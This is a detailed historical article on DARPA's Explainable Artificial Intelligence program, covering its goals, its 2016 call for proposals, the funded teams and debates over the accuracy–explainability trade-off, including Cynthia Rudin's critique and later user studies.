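# DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program, 2017 to 2021

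## Why DARPA wanted AI that explains itself, up to 2017

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program was a research effort of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. From May 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid eleven teams from universities and companies to build learning systems that explain their decisions to the people who use them, and a twelfth team to study the psychology of explanation. Explainable AI is also the name of the wider research field, which began before the program and has continued since it ended.

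By the mid-2010s, software that learns from data could label photographs, transcribe speech and beat champions at Go, but it could not explain its individual outputs to users. In its call for proposals for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA predicted that this lack of explanations would limit how useful such systems could be, especially to the armed forces.

### How DARPA runs research

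The US government founded DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik the year before. It belongs to the Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had a little more than 200 government employees and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, nearly all of which went to outside researchers. Industry did 62% of the work in fiscal 2020 and universities did 18%. DARPA calls a team under contract a "performer".

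About 100 of those employees were program managers, who have unusual freedom. A program manager thinks up a program, chooses the teams and can end a failing project. Managers need the agreement of the agency's leadership but don't have to consult outside reviewers. They usually stay three to five years, and a project usually gets funding for about as long, which is enough to find out whether an idea is feasible. The manager sets milestones in advance and judges progress by them. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say the constant turnover makes the agency lose institutional memory and can lead it to pay for the same work twice.

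The XAI program followed this pattern, with David Gunning of DARPA's Information Innovation Office as its manager and a fixed term of four years.

### What a trained model computes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by Gunning (2017), gives the example of a photograph that the software labels "cat" with a probability of 0.93. Engineers collect correctly labeled photographs, and a training procedure, rather than a person, finds the rule for recognizing cats.

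In a deep neural network, the rule consists of numbers called weights, arranged in layers of small computing units. Suppose one unit receives the brightness of three pixels, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and has the weights 1.5, −0.7 and 2.0. It multiplies each brightness by the matching weight and adds the results: 0.30 − 0.63 + 0.80 = 0.47. In a common design, the unit passes a positive sum to the next layer and replaces a negative one with zero. John Launchbury, who directed the Information Innovation Office, described how such a network is trained in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The weights start random, so the first answers are wrong. The training procedure compares each answer with the right one, works backward through the layers adjusting the weights a little, and repeats this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

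Launchbury also described the result geometrically. Photographs of one face form a clump in the space of all possible images, tangled with the clumps that other faces form. Each layer stretches and squashes the space a little, until the clumps are separate at the last layer.

An engineer can print out every weight in such a network, but the printout doesn't help a user understand why the network classified a photograph as a cat. An image classifier of the period had tens of millions of weights. None had a label such as "whisker", and the effect of each depended on many others and on the picture. Units in early layers tend to respond to simple shapes and units in later layers to more abstract things, but training does not attach names to either. A full record of the arithmetic would be accurate, but it would show only that "cat" received the highest number.

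Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty. The software, called an agent, tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. A simulated drone might earn 10 points for delivering a package, lose 100 for a crash and lose 1 for every second in the air. After thousands of flights, it might take a long detour around a ridge. An operator cannot tell from the flight path whether the detour is sensible or exploits a quirk of the simulator, because the reason for each turn lies in rewards that come later.

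One of the simplest aids for understanding image classifiers is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. One way to make it is to cover one patch of the photograph at a time with a gray square and run the classifier again. If the probability of "cat" drops from 0.93 to 0.41 when the square hides the ears but barely changes when it hides the sofa, the ears appear bright on the map and the sofa appears dark. The map shows the user that the ears mattered, but not whether the classifier relied on their shape, their fur, or their edge against the wall.

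### MYCIN and the explanations of the 1970s

Researchers had wanted software to explain itself for decades. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of if-then rules the researchers had written with help from medical specialists. Its builders wanted it to explain itself because, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, both specialists and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could account for its actions.

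MYCIN explained its reasoning by printing its inference steps. During a consultation, the physician could type WHY instead of answering one of the program's questions. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that the answer would help to settle. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed that conclusion, and so on up to the main goal of the consultation. The command HOW displayed the rules and facts behind a conclusion. One printout concerned whether a bacterial culture came from a sterile source. It listed three established facts: that sterility at this body site depends on how staff collect the sample, that they had used a recognized method, and that nobody knew whether they had taken care. Under the rule, these facts were "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the source was sterile.

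A physician could read that and disagree with it, which no one can do with a table of weights. But the printout only repeated the rule. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, reused its explanations in a program for teaching medical students and found that the students could learn little from them. His paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* analyzes the problem, using examples such as a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. A student who asked why would get the rule back. The reason, that the drug settles in growing bone and discolors the teeth, was nowhere in the program. The program didn't state the strategy of the diagnosis either, because the people who wrote the rules had built it implicitly into the order of the conditions. In 1993, Clancey recalled that he had labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By then he thought a better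 label would have been the researchers' representations of what three doctors knew.

Gunning and Aha wrote of the early systems in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation. This is one reason the program assigned a team to work on psychology. Expert systems were also expensive to build and broke down in complex real-world situations. Researchers got better results from methods that form their own internal representations, such as deep networks, but lost the readable steps. For this reason, DARPA called the problem of explainability partly a result of AI's success.

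### Analysts, operators and six questions

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the software toolkit that came out of it. DARPA published the call in August 2016. The call focuses on end users, people who must act on what a system recommends or does. DARPA had little interest in helping engineers debug their own models. The call uses two kinds of user to represent the rest, and the program's two application areas, data analytics and autonomy, are based on them.

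One example is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large amounts of video, images and text and flags items for attention, such as two trucks that seem to be loading cargo. The analyst has to decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue. Gunning and Aha say the algorithms often raise false alarms and become less accurate as new data drift away from the training data. The analyst also has to judge whether a flagged item supports the hypothesis under study or counts against it, and a probability alone is little help with that. The scenario was close to real practice. By 2021 the US military services were using learning systems to detect objects in drone video and alert people on the battlefield, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA developing AI into a mission-critical partner* (2021).

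The other user is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, on a series of missions. In the scenario from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the operator gets the explanation in a review after the mission and uses it to decide which tasks to give the vehicle next time. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as the choice of a route, not low-level motor control.

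Gunning summed up what these users lack in six questions, which he put on nearly every version of his slides. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single decision, such as why the software flagged one truck and not the one beside it. "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" concern the system as a whole. An operator might need to know that a drone's policy works well over open country but poorly among buildings. To answer "When can I trust you?", the user has to apply that knowledge and decide whether to rely on the system in a particular case. DARPA's aim was appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. An explanation that only made people more confident would not meet that aim when the system was wrong.

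Gunning committed less firmly to the last question, "How do I correct an error?", than to the others. In his list of what a user of the finished system should be able to say, the matching statement was only "I know why you erred". He qualified correcting mistakes with "perhaps" in the program's concept and treated it as extra credit in the evaluation plan.

The call has examples and an argument but no evidence that explanations would improve an analyst's or operator's decisions. It was reasonable in 2016 to guess that they would, but this was the claim that most needed testing, and DARPA planned experiments in which people would do a task with the system's explanations.

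Complexity is also only one obstacle to understanding an automated decision. The psychology team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), discusses a list of obstacles by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Some algorithms are trade secrets, and some are too complex for a layperson. Others use sensible information but still reach unreasonable or discriminatory results. In some cases, people understand the algorithm well enough but want to know whether it is consistent with law or morality. According to the review, explainable AI has a role mainly where the obstacle is complexity, as it was in DARPA's two scenarios.

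### Three waves of AI

Launchbury placed the program within a larger history of AI, which he divided into three waves. He began using this scheme in 2015, partly to put his office's research portfolio into context, according to *The Trajectory of AI* from Galois, the company he founded and later rejoined. The scheme is best read with that purpose in mind, because Launchbury was explaining what his office paid for and why it should pay for more.

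Launchbury called the first wave "handcrafted knowledge". Experts write rules and a computer works out their consequences, as in tax software or a chess program. Such systems reason well within a narrow field, but they cannot learn and are poor at perceiving the world. His example was DARPA's race for driverless cars over 150 miles of desert. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, in part because the vision systems could not tell a rock from a shadow. In 2005 five cars finished, and he credited machine learning and its handling of probabilities.

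The second wave, statistical learning, includes the neural networks described above. Launchbury called it "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", according to Technica Curiosa. An engineer could make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99% certainty by adding a distortion to the photograph too faint for a person to notice. He also complained about how much data these systems needed. A system might need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn to read handwriting, while a child needs one or two.

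The third wave, contextual adaptation, was a forecast. Launchbury expected that combining handcrafted knowledge with statistical learning would produce systems that build models to explain what they perceive, and use those models to reason. For handwriting, such a model would describe how the hand moves to form each digit. The software could then compare a new scrawl with the strokes for a four and for a nine, and learn from just one or two examples. Asked about the cat, the system would point to ears, paws and fur.

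DARPA's program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists XAI among a handful of programs expected to make third-wave systems possible. By October 2018, explanation had become the label for the whole wave. DARPA slides (2018) label the first wave, from the 1960s to the 1980s, "describe", the second, from the 1990s onward, "recognize", and the emerging third wave "explain". In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, Peter Highnam of DARPA conceded that work on the "recognize" systems was far from finished.

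In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs. More than 20 programs were then looking for ways beyond statistical learning, and over 60 more applied AI in some form. The campaign's aims included more robust and secure systems, lower demands for data and power, and faster vetting for security clearances. DARPA named explainability and common-sense reasoning as examples of the next generation of algorithms. The XAI program was already sixteen months old, so it did not originate in AI Next. DARPA now lists the campaign as complete.

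Much of what Launchbury forecast has since arrived, mostly through a different method than he expected. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can pick up a new task from one or two examples in the user's instructions, apply knowledge from one field to another and reason through long problems. But they are still neural networks built by statistical learning, and they needed vastly more training data than the handwriting readers he complained about. Many now write and run conventional programs as they work, which is closer to the combination he had in mind. They will also answer the question about the cat much as he hoped, by citing ears, paws and fur. But a model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text, and the features it lists may not be the ones that led it to answer "cat".

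## The 2016 call for proposals and the teams it selected

DARPA published its call for proposals on August 10, 2016, and met with interested researchers the next day. Researchers had until November 1 to propose four years of work, starting around May 1, 2017. DARPA divided the program into two technical areas. In one, called "explainable learners", several teams would each build a learning system that explains itself. In the other, one team would study the psychology of explanation and advise everyone else. A government evaluator would test the systems.

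The program was unclassified, and DARPA did not expect to restrict publication. In the call, Gunning encouraged open-source software and did not specify the size of the awards. At the meeting, he gave planning figures of 8 to 12 development teams, each receiving about $800,000 to $2 million a year.

### A model and an interface in one system

Each development team had to build an explainable model and an explanation interface. An explainable model is a learned model that the team has built, changed or approximated to explain its decisions. The explanation interface presents explanations to the user and lets the user question them.

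Gunning asked every team to develop models and interfaces together, rather than having DARPA hire separate teams for each. He thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from the right combination of machine learning and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software. Each team needed a group from each field. The two parts had equal weight, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), a set of answers to bidders.

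The call offers little argument beyond that, but there is a good case for developing the model and the interface together. An interface can present only what its designers can extract from the model. If they start after the model is finished, they may find that nothing in it corresponds to the user's question. A readable model is not enough by itself, as Clancey had found when students learned little from MYCIN's rules.

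Gunning's example of a working interface came from a 2015 paper by Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues, who wrote principles for explaining a system, built a prototype that followed them and tested it on users. Their model was a naive Bayes text classifier, which sorts documents by how often each word occurs in each category. An interface for such a model can list the words that counted for and against a category, because the calculation consists mostly of combining the evidence from each word. Deep networks don't provide such a list, and Gunning wanted interfaces that could explain these more complex models. A team could also design an interface for an existing learning method.

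The emphasis on users also explains the program's name. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted effective explanations to make systems understandable. The name also reflected the program's interest in the psychology of explanation. "Interpretable" and "transparent" usually describe a model, such as a short list of rules, regardless of whether anyone reads it. An explanation has to work for a particular person, and it can fail even when the model is simple.

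### One decision, from training data to the analyst

For the clip of two trucks that seem to be loading cargo, a team would begin with training data, perhaps thousands of clips that people had labeled "loading", "refueling" or "parked", along with written reports from the same places. DARPA preferred such mixtures of video and other data because it wanted problems in which a useful explanation would contain more than a viewer could see in the video.

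The team then trains a model. A conventional classifier might label the new clip "loading" with a probability of 0.87, and the analyst would see only the label and the number. In the proposed system, the model must also supply material for an explanation, such as separate internal results for "people carrying objects" and "open tailgate", and a link to a report that mentions a delivery.

The interface turns this material into an explanation. It might display a statement that people carried boxes from one truck to the other, highlight the frames that show this, and add that the software ruled out refueling because it detected no hose. The analyst opens those frames. If the "boxes" are shadows, she discards the clip as a false alarm. If they are boxes, she reports it or looks for more evidence.

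The evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and the effect of the explanations on the user's work. For comparison, the evaluator would also test existing learning methods with a basic interface. Gunning noted in the call that the system's decisions and explanations could affect the user's performance "positively or negatively". In this example, a fluent explanation of a false alarm might persuade the analyst to report the shadows.

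In the autonomy problem, a team would use reinforcement learning to train a vehicle, such as a drone, in a simulator instead of on labeled clips. Gunning expected the explanations to cover more than the learned policy, because such a vehicle also depends on conventional software for planning and control. DARPA chose the two areas because each paired an important kind of machine learning with a military need: classification with intelligence analysis, and reinforcement learning with autonomous systems.

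DARPA accepted some human help during training but told teams to avoid methods that needed a lot of hand-entered knowledge. Without this restriction, a team could have returned to the expert systems of the 1970s, which had readable rules but were expensive. The evaluator might record the hours people spent on each model.

### Deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction

Gunning described three strategies for producing explainable models. Bidders could combine them or propose something else.

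Deep explanation means changing or extending a neural network so that it yields explanations. One of Gunning's examples was the deconvolutional network, which researchers used to see what the units of an image classifier respond to. They started with a unit that a photograph had strongly activated and ran the computation backward to the pixels, producing a picture of the pattern that activated the unit, such as a wheel. Other researchers had linked units to named concepts, so that software could list the objects and actions behind its classification of a video.

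Gunning also suggested borrowing from automatic image captioning. One network classifies the picture, and a second network, trained on sentences written by people, generates the explanation. Gunning's program update of November 2017 gives the example of a sentence that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker by its black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown. Because the second network learns from what people write about woodpeckers, it could mention the red spot even if the classifier had relied on the tree bark. According to the call, one advantage of this method is that no one has to identify the features the original network uses.

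An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can follow. Gunning's first example was the Bayesian rule list, in which the training procedure searches for a short series of if-then rules that fits the data. For the trucks, the list might give a 90% probability of loading if people carry objects between the vehicles, 40% if they do not but a tailgate is open, and 2% in all other cases. The analyst can read the entire model. Its rules resemble MYCIN's, except that software has learned them from data.

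Gunning also listed models of cause and effect, models that represent a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes, much as in Launchbury's forecast, and stochastic grammars. A stochastic grammar divides a picture of a person into head, torso and limbs, as a grammar divides a sentence into phrases, and assigns probabilities to the alternatives. Gunning thought such models were worth funding even if they were less accurate than deep networks.

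Model induction means inferring an approximate, understandable model from the inputs and outputs of an opaque one. The example in the call was a 2016 method by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, now known as LIME. If a classifier gives a video frame a 0.87 probability of "loading", LIME hides many random combinations of regions in the frame, runs the classifier on each altered version and fits a simple sum to the results. The sum might start at 0.17 and add 0.50 if the boxes are visible, 0.20 if the tailgate is visible and nothing for the road, which shows the user that the boxes mattered most.

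The method works with almost any model because it only has to run the model, not look inside it. But the sum describes the classifier's behavior only for versions of this one frame, and may be wrong for the next frame.

Gunning thought richer techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though such explanations can be false. His initial list of measures included users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust, but did not separately list whether an explanation matched the model's computation. A false explanation would show up only indirectly, for example if users who believed it made poor predictions about the system.

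### Experts in the task, not in AI

When bidders asked who the user would be, DARPA answered that the user was an expert in the task but not in machine learning or AI. For the later tests, the evaluator would recruit people with average expertise in the problem area. Bidders could therefore assume that an analyst would know what a loading operation looks like, but not what a neural network layer is.

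Teams didn't have to tailor explanations to users with different levels of knowledge. The experiments were simpler as a result, but could not show whether the same explanation would also help a novice. DARPA wanted users to be able to ask for more detail, though it did not require a dialogue. When a bidder asked whether a single explanation would be enough, DARPA answered, "Sure, if you can provide the perfect explanation in one turn."

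The explanation had to provide an understandable rationale for the system's decision, but it did not have to persuade the user that it was correct. DARPA expected systems to report their uncertainty, since this would help users learn the systems' strengths and weaknesses. It would fund research on how explanations create trust, but not on trust between people and machines in general.

DARPA was less strict about the test problems than about the user. Its first priority was a "creative and compelling" problem that would drive research, followed by one that belonged to one of the two areas, and lastly one that closely matched the multimedia or drone scenario. The problems did not have to concern defense. The candidates in Gunning's November 2017 update included visual question answering (answering a written question about an image), recognizing activities in video, playing strategy games and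 controlling vehicles.

This freedom had a drawback. Almost any adult is an expert at answering questions about everyday photographs, so a team could easily find suitable users. The call already included plans for some tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Such tests can show whether an explanation helps someone understand an image classifier, but they are weaker evidence about whether it helps an analyst who has to judge hours of drone video.

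### Demonstrations, then common tests

DARPA planned the program in two phases. The first would be 18 months of technology demonstrations, in which each team would choose its own test problem and evaluate its own system. Each team would demonstrate its system at program meetings after 6 and 12 months and run a formal evaluation in months 14 to 16. Meanwhile, the government evaluator would work with the teams to define common test problems and measures.

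The second phase would consist of 30 months of comparative evaluations, with the teams working on those common problems. The evaluator would run most of the tests, in two rounds, with help from the teams. The systems would stay on the teams' computers, and test users would reach them through a web page. At the end, the teams would deliver their software as libraries and toolkits.

The psychology team was due to deliver a summary of existing theories after one year and a computational model of explanation after two. DARPA hoped this model could predict how well the development teams' explanations would work, and planned to compare the model's predictions with the results of the second phase.

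The common tests were meant to keep projects from each having a problem tailored to them. If one team explains answers about photographs and another explains cooking videos, a difference in their results may come from the tasks rather than the explanations. Gunning also asked bidders to consider problems that could grow into an open international competition. But it would have been hard to find common problems for the range of systems that DARPA went on to fund.

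The first formal evaluations took place in the fall of 2018. Under the original plan, the government evaluator would consult the teams and then define the problems for the second phase. Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that the developers and the evaluator would select those problems.

### The twelve teams

Three of the eleven development teams worked on both challenge problems, three on autonomy only and five on data analytics only. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led the psychology team. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, with David Aha in charge. The table lists the teams from Gunning's November 2017 update, with some details of their methods from Gunning and Aha.

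| Lead institution | Partners | Model approach | Explanation interface | Challenge problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Deep networks, some made of modules for separate steps, and additional networks trained to explain them | Explanations that come directly from the model, and others chosen by reasoning about the user's beliefs | Both |
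| Charles River Analytics | University of Massachusetts, Brown University | Causal model inferred from experiments on a trained network | Interactive narratives about causes and effects | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Oregon State University, Michigan State University | Graphs that divide scenes, events and tasks into parts, combined with deep networks | Dialogue about the parts of a concept, causes and alternatives, and the value of an action | Both |
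| Oregon State University | None | Programs that leave some choices open for reinforcement learning to fill in | Visual and written explanations for test pilots | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Carnegie Mellon University, University of Edinburgh, University of Michigan, West Point | Deep networks linked to a computer model of human thinking | Interactive displays of a drone's situation, actions and policy, with tools for training it further | Autonomy |
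| Carnegie Mellon University | Stanford University | Reinforcement learning with explainable policies, and methods for explaining existing policies | Interactive explanations of systems that change over time | Autonomy |
| SRI International | University of Toronto, University of Guelph, University of California, San Diego | Deep networks that give more weight to the relevant parts of an input | Written justifications shown with visual evidence | Analytics |
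| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Georgia Institute of Technology, MIT, University of Texas at Austin | Deep networks with concept labels on individual units | Statements, highlighted images, similar cases and arguments against other answers | Analytics |
| University of Texas at Dallas | UCLA, Texas A&M University, Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | Models that combine logic with probability and allow efficient calculation | Diagrams that users can explore and correct | Analytics |
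| Texas A&M University | Washington State University | Deep network for predictions and a simpler model that imitates it for explanations | Heat maps and clusters of topics | Analytics |
| Rutgers University | None | Selection of the training examples that best explain a model's decision | Examples similar and dissimilar to the user's case | Analytics |
| IHMC | MacroCognition, Michigan Technological University | Psychological model of explanation instead of a learning system | None | Psychology |

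The teams fit only loosely into the three strategies. Gunning listed six of the eleven under deep explanation, including Charles River Analytics, whose causal model he also used as an example of model induction. He put Rutgers under model induction, although its method selects examples rather than building a simpler model. UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and Texas A&M each led one team and contributed to another.

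Several teams included people whose earlier work Gunning had cited in the call. Trevor Darrell, who led the Berkeley team, had helped develop the method in which a second network writes the explanation. Song-Chun Zhu, who led the UCLA team, had worked on stochastic grammars, and David Jensen of the Charles River team had worked on learning causal models. Burnett, a coauthor of Gunning's example of an explanation interface, joined the Oregon State team. This overlap is not surprising in a small field, but it means that DARPA was partly paying researchers to extend methods they had already begun to develop.

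The IHMC team, led by Robert Hoffman, included William Clancey, who had written about the shortcomings of MYCIN's explanations more than thirty years earlier.

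## The chart of performance against explainability and its critics, 2016 to 2026

DARPA used a chart to explain why it wanted such a mix of methods, and later papers on explainable AI often cite that chart. The vertical axis is learning performance, such as predictive accuracy, and the horizontal axis is explainability. Deep learning is at the top left, with the best performance and the least explainability. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, are at the bottom right. Between them are methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and graphical models, which represent probabilities as a network of linked variables.

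Gunning and Aha label the chart "notional". Neither axis has a scale, and DARPA did not plot the points from data. They write only that there "seems to be" a tension and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. A second version of the chart shows the program's goal. The three strategies would move the points to the right, making the methods more explainable without lowering their performance.

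The downward slope could mean several things. It may be only a correlation among the methods that existed in 2016, when those with the best results were usually the hardest to explain. That correlation could appear even if accuracy and explainability never conflicted, because engineers use different methods for different problems. Deep networks earned their reputation largely on photographs and speech, while decision trees are common for tables of patient or loan records.

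The slope could also mean that no model can be both highly accurate and easy to explain. A single counterexample would refute this claim. DARPA can hardly have believed it, since it would have made the program's goal impossible.

Someone building a system would want to know how much less accurate an interpretable model would be on a given task. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate on the training data than the best model of any kind. But the difference can be zero, and only measurement can show how large it is. On new data the simpler model may do better, because a complex model can fit chance patterns in the training data.

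### Rudin's objection

The chart's most prominent critic is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who reprinted it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) with a caption calling it "fictional". She wrote that the chart looks like the result of running several algorithms on one dataset, but that nobody had run that experiment. She also asked which algorithms such an experiment would include, and whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Anyone can produce such a slope artificially by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls. She thanked DARPA, among other funders, in the paper.

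Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. She goes further for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with a clear meaning for each column, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that deep networks and random forests often do no better on such data than short rule lists or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a probability.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. She compared it with a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS and the rule list had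 similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

This is good evidence against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence against DARPA's chart. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, not because it is a complex learned model. As Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it. Her broader evidence is more relevant. Standard and interpretable learning methods predicted repeat offenses with about the same accuracy, across many definitions of the offense. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models were as accurate as black boxes on the contest's data.

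CORELS finds its rules by minimizing the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. Suppose λ is 0.01, and a list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong while a list of ten gets 31% wrong. The short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, so CORELS selects the short list. At this λ, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The formula allows for a trade-off between accuracy and length on a given task, but Rudin argues that on many real tables a short list loses little or no accuracy. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

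Rudin also has a theory of why simple models should often be accurate enough. It concerns the Rashomon set, her term for all the models that come close to the best achievable accuracy on a dataset. Researchers cannot tell from a finite dataset which of these models is right, so the set may be large and its members may make quite different predictions. If it is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. As evidence, she notes that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

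The argument is plausible for predicting repeat offenses, where much of what decides the outcome is missing from the records and no model can predict very well. But it is only a hypothesis about probabilities, because a large set of models can still contain none that a person can read. For example, millions of differently trained networks might recognize cats equally well even if no short list of rules about pixels could.

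She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model notice problems in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models ended up being simple. DARPA's chart shows each method as a fixed point, so it leaves out this process.

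### Her case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thought the chart mattered because it gave researchers a reason to build black boxes and explain them afterward. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones.

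An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misstate how the model produces them. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Saliency maps can fail to show why a model chose one label over another. In one of her examples, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a flute.

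These are serious problems for model induction, but Rudin's general argument goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" may be exactly true of a black box, although it describes only one case. Her objection to such counterfactual explanations is instead that several changes might reverse the decision, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

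She proposed that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such measurements would also have improved DARPA's chart, whose points were notional.

### Images, games and language

DARPA's scenarios involved video, text and drones, not tables of data about defendants. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in image recognition. In an appendix, she suggests that researchers concentrate on images and speech because the choice of algorithm makes a difference there. The inputs are pixels and sound samples, which mean little individually.

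Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares parts of a new photograph with typical patches it selected from the training photographs during training, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It weights the similarities and adds them up to choose a species. The user sees the matching patches, which the network actually uses to decide. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

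The bird network is evidence against a necessary trade-off in image recognition, but it is "interpretable" only in a looser sense. A person can check every step of the Florida rule list. In the bird network, a person can see that it matched one throat to another but not how it measured the similarity, because a deep network does the measuring.

Rudin did not test games or language. Her argument is about high-stakes decisions, which excludes most games but not the drones that DARPA wanted to train by similar methods. No known rule list or additive model plays Go or answers open-ended questions as well as the best deep networks. Such a model may be possible, but anyone choosing a method for these tasks today faces a trade-off much like the one DARPA drew. Even *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, claims only that simple and accurate models exist for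 "so many" real datasets, rather than all.

### Measuring both axes

To test the chart, researchers need a scale for explainability. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreed definition of an explanation and no established way to evaluate one. Researchers have either asked users how good an explanation seems or tested what users can do with it.

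In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues trained five kinds of model on data from 303 heart patients, with 13 measurements each, and on 3,762 brain scans, some of which showed tumors. They then recruited medical students online, 100 for the heart data and 101 for the scans. The students saw how each model arrived at a prediction, but not the models' accuracy, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

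| Model | Accuracy, heart table | Median rating | Accuracy, brain scans | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The students' ratings fell into three groups instead of along a slope, with the tree-based models highest, linear regression and support vector machines lower, and the neural network lowest. Linear regression was the least accurate model in both cases but, contrary to the usual charts, not the easiest to understand. The other four models did not differ significantly in accuracy on the heart data, but the neural network was far more accurate than the rest on the scans. An earlier study of four datasets by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) found a similarly uneven pattern.

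The scan results, however, exaggerate the gap. Linear regression was not a serious alternative for this task. It was 44% accurate, while a program that always answered "no tumor" would have been right for about 55% of the scans. The ratings also favored random forests, because the students did not see all 100 trees. The neural network came with no explanation, so its low rating is not surprising.

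In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added explanations to the network for brain scans and asked 98 students to rate them. The median rating rose from 2 without an explanation to 6 when the display highlighted the region that affected the prediction, and also to 6 when it showed similar scans with their predictions. Accuracy stayed at 89% because the network didn't change. DARPA wanted this move to the right on the chart, but the ratings measured only how good the explanations seemed. Herm and colleagues did not test whether the students understood the network or made better decisions.

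Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested how well people understood models for two public-policy problems. One was to predict which students would fail, using 1,044 Portuguese school records. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. For each problem, 168 people who worked in education or real estate tried one interpretable model, either a decision tree or linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the black box with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

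Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house and name the model's most important input overall. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the top question as the most important input, even when the instructions indicated otherwise.

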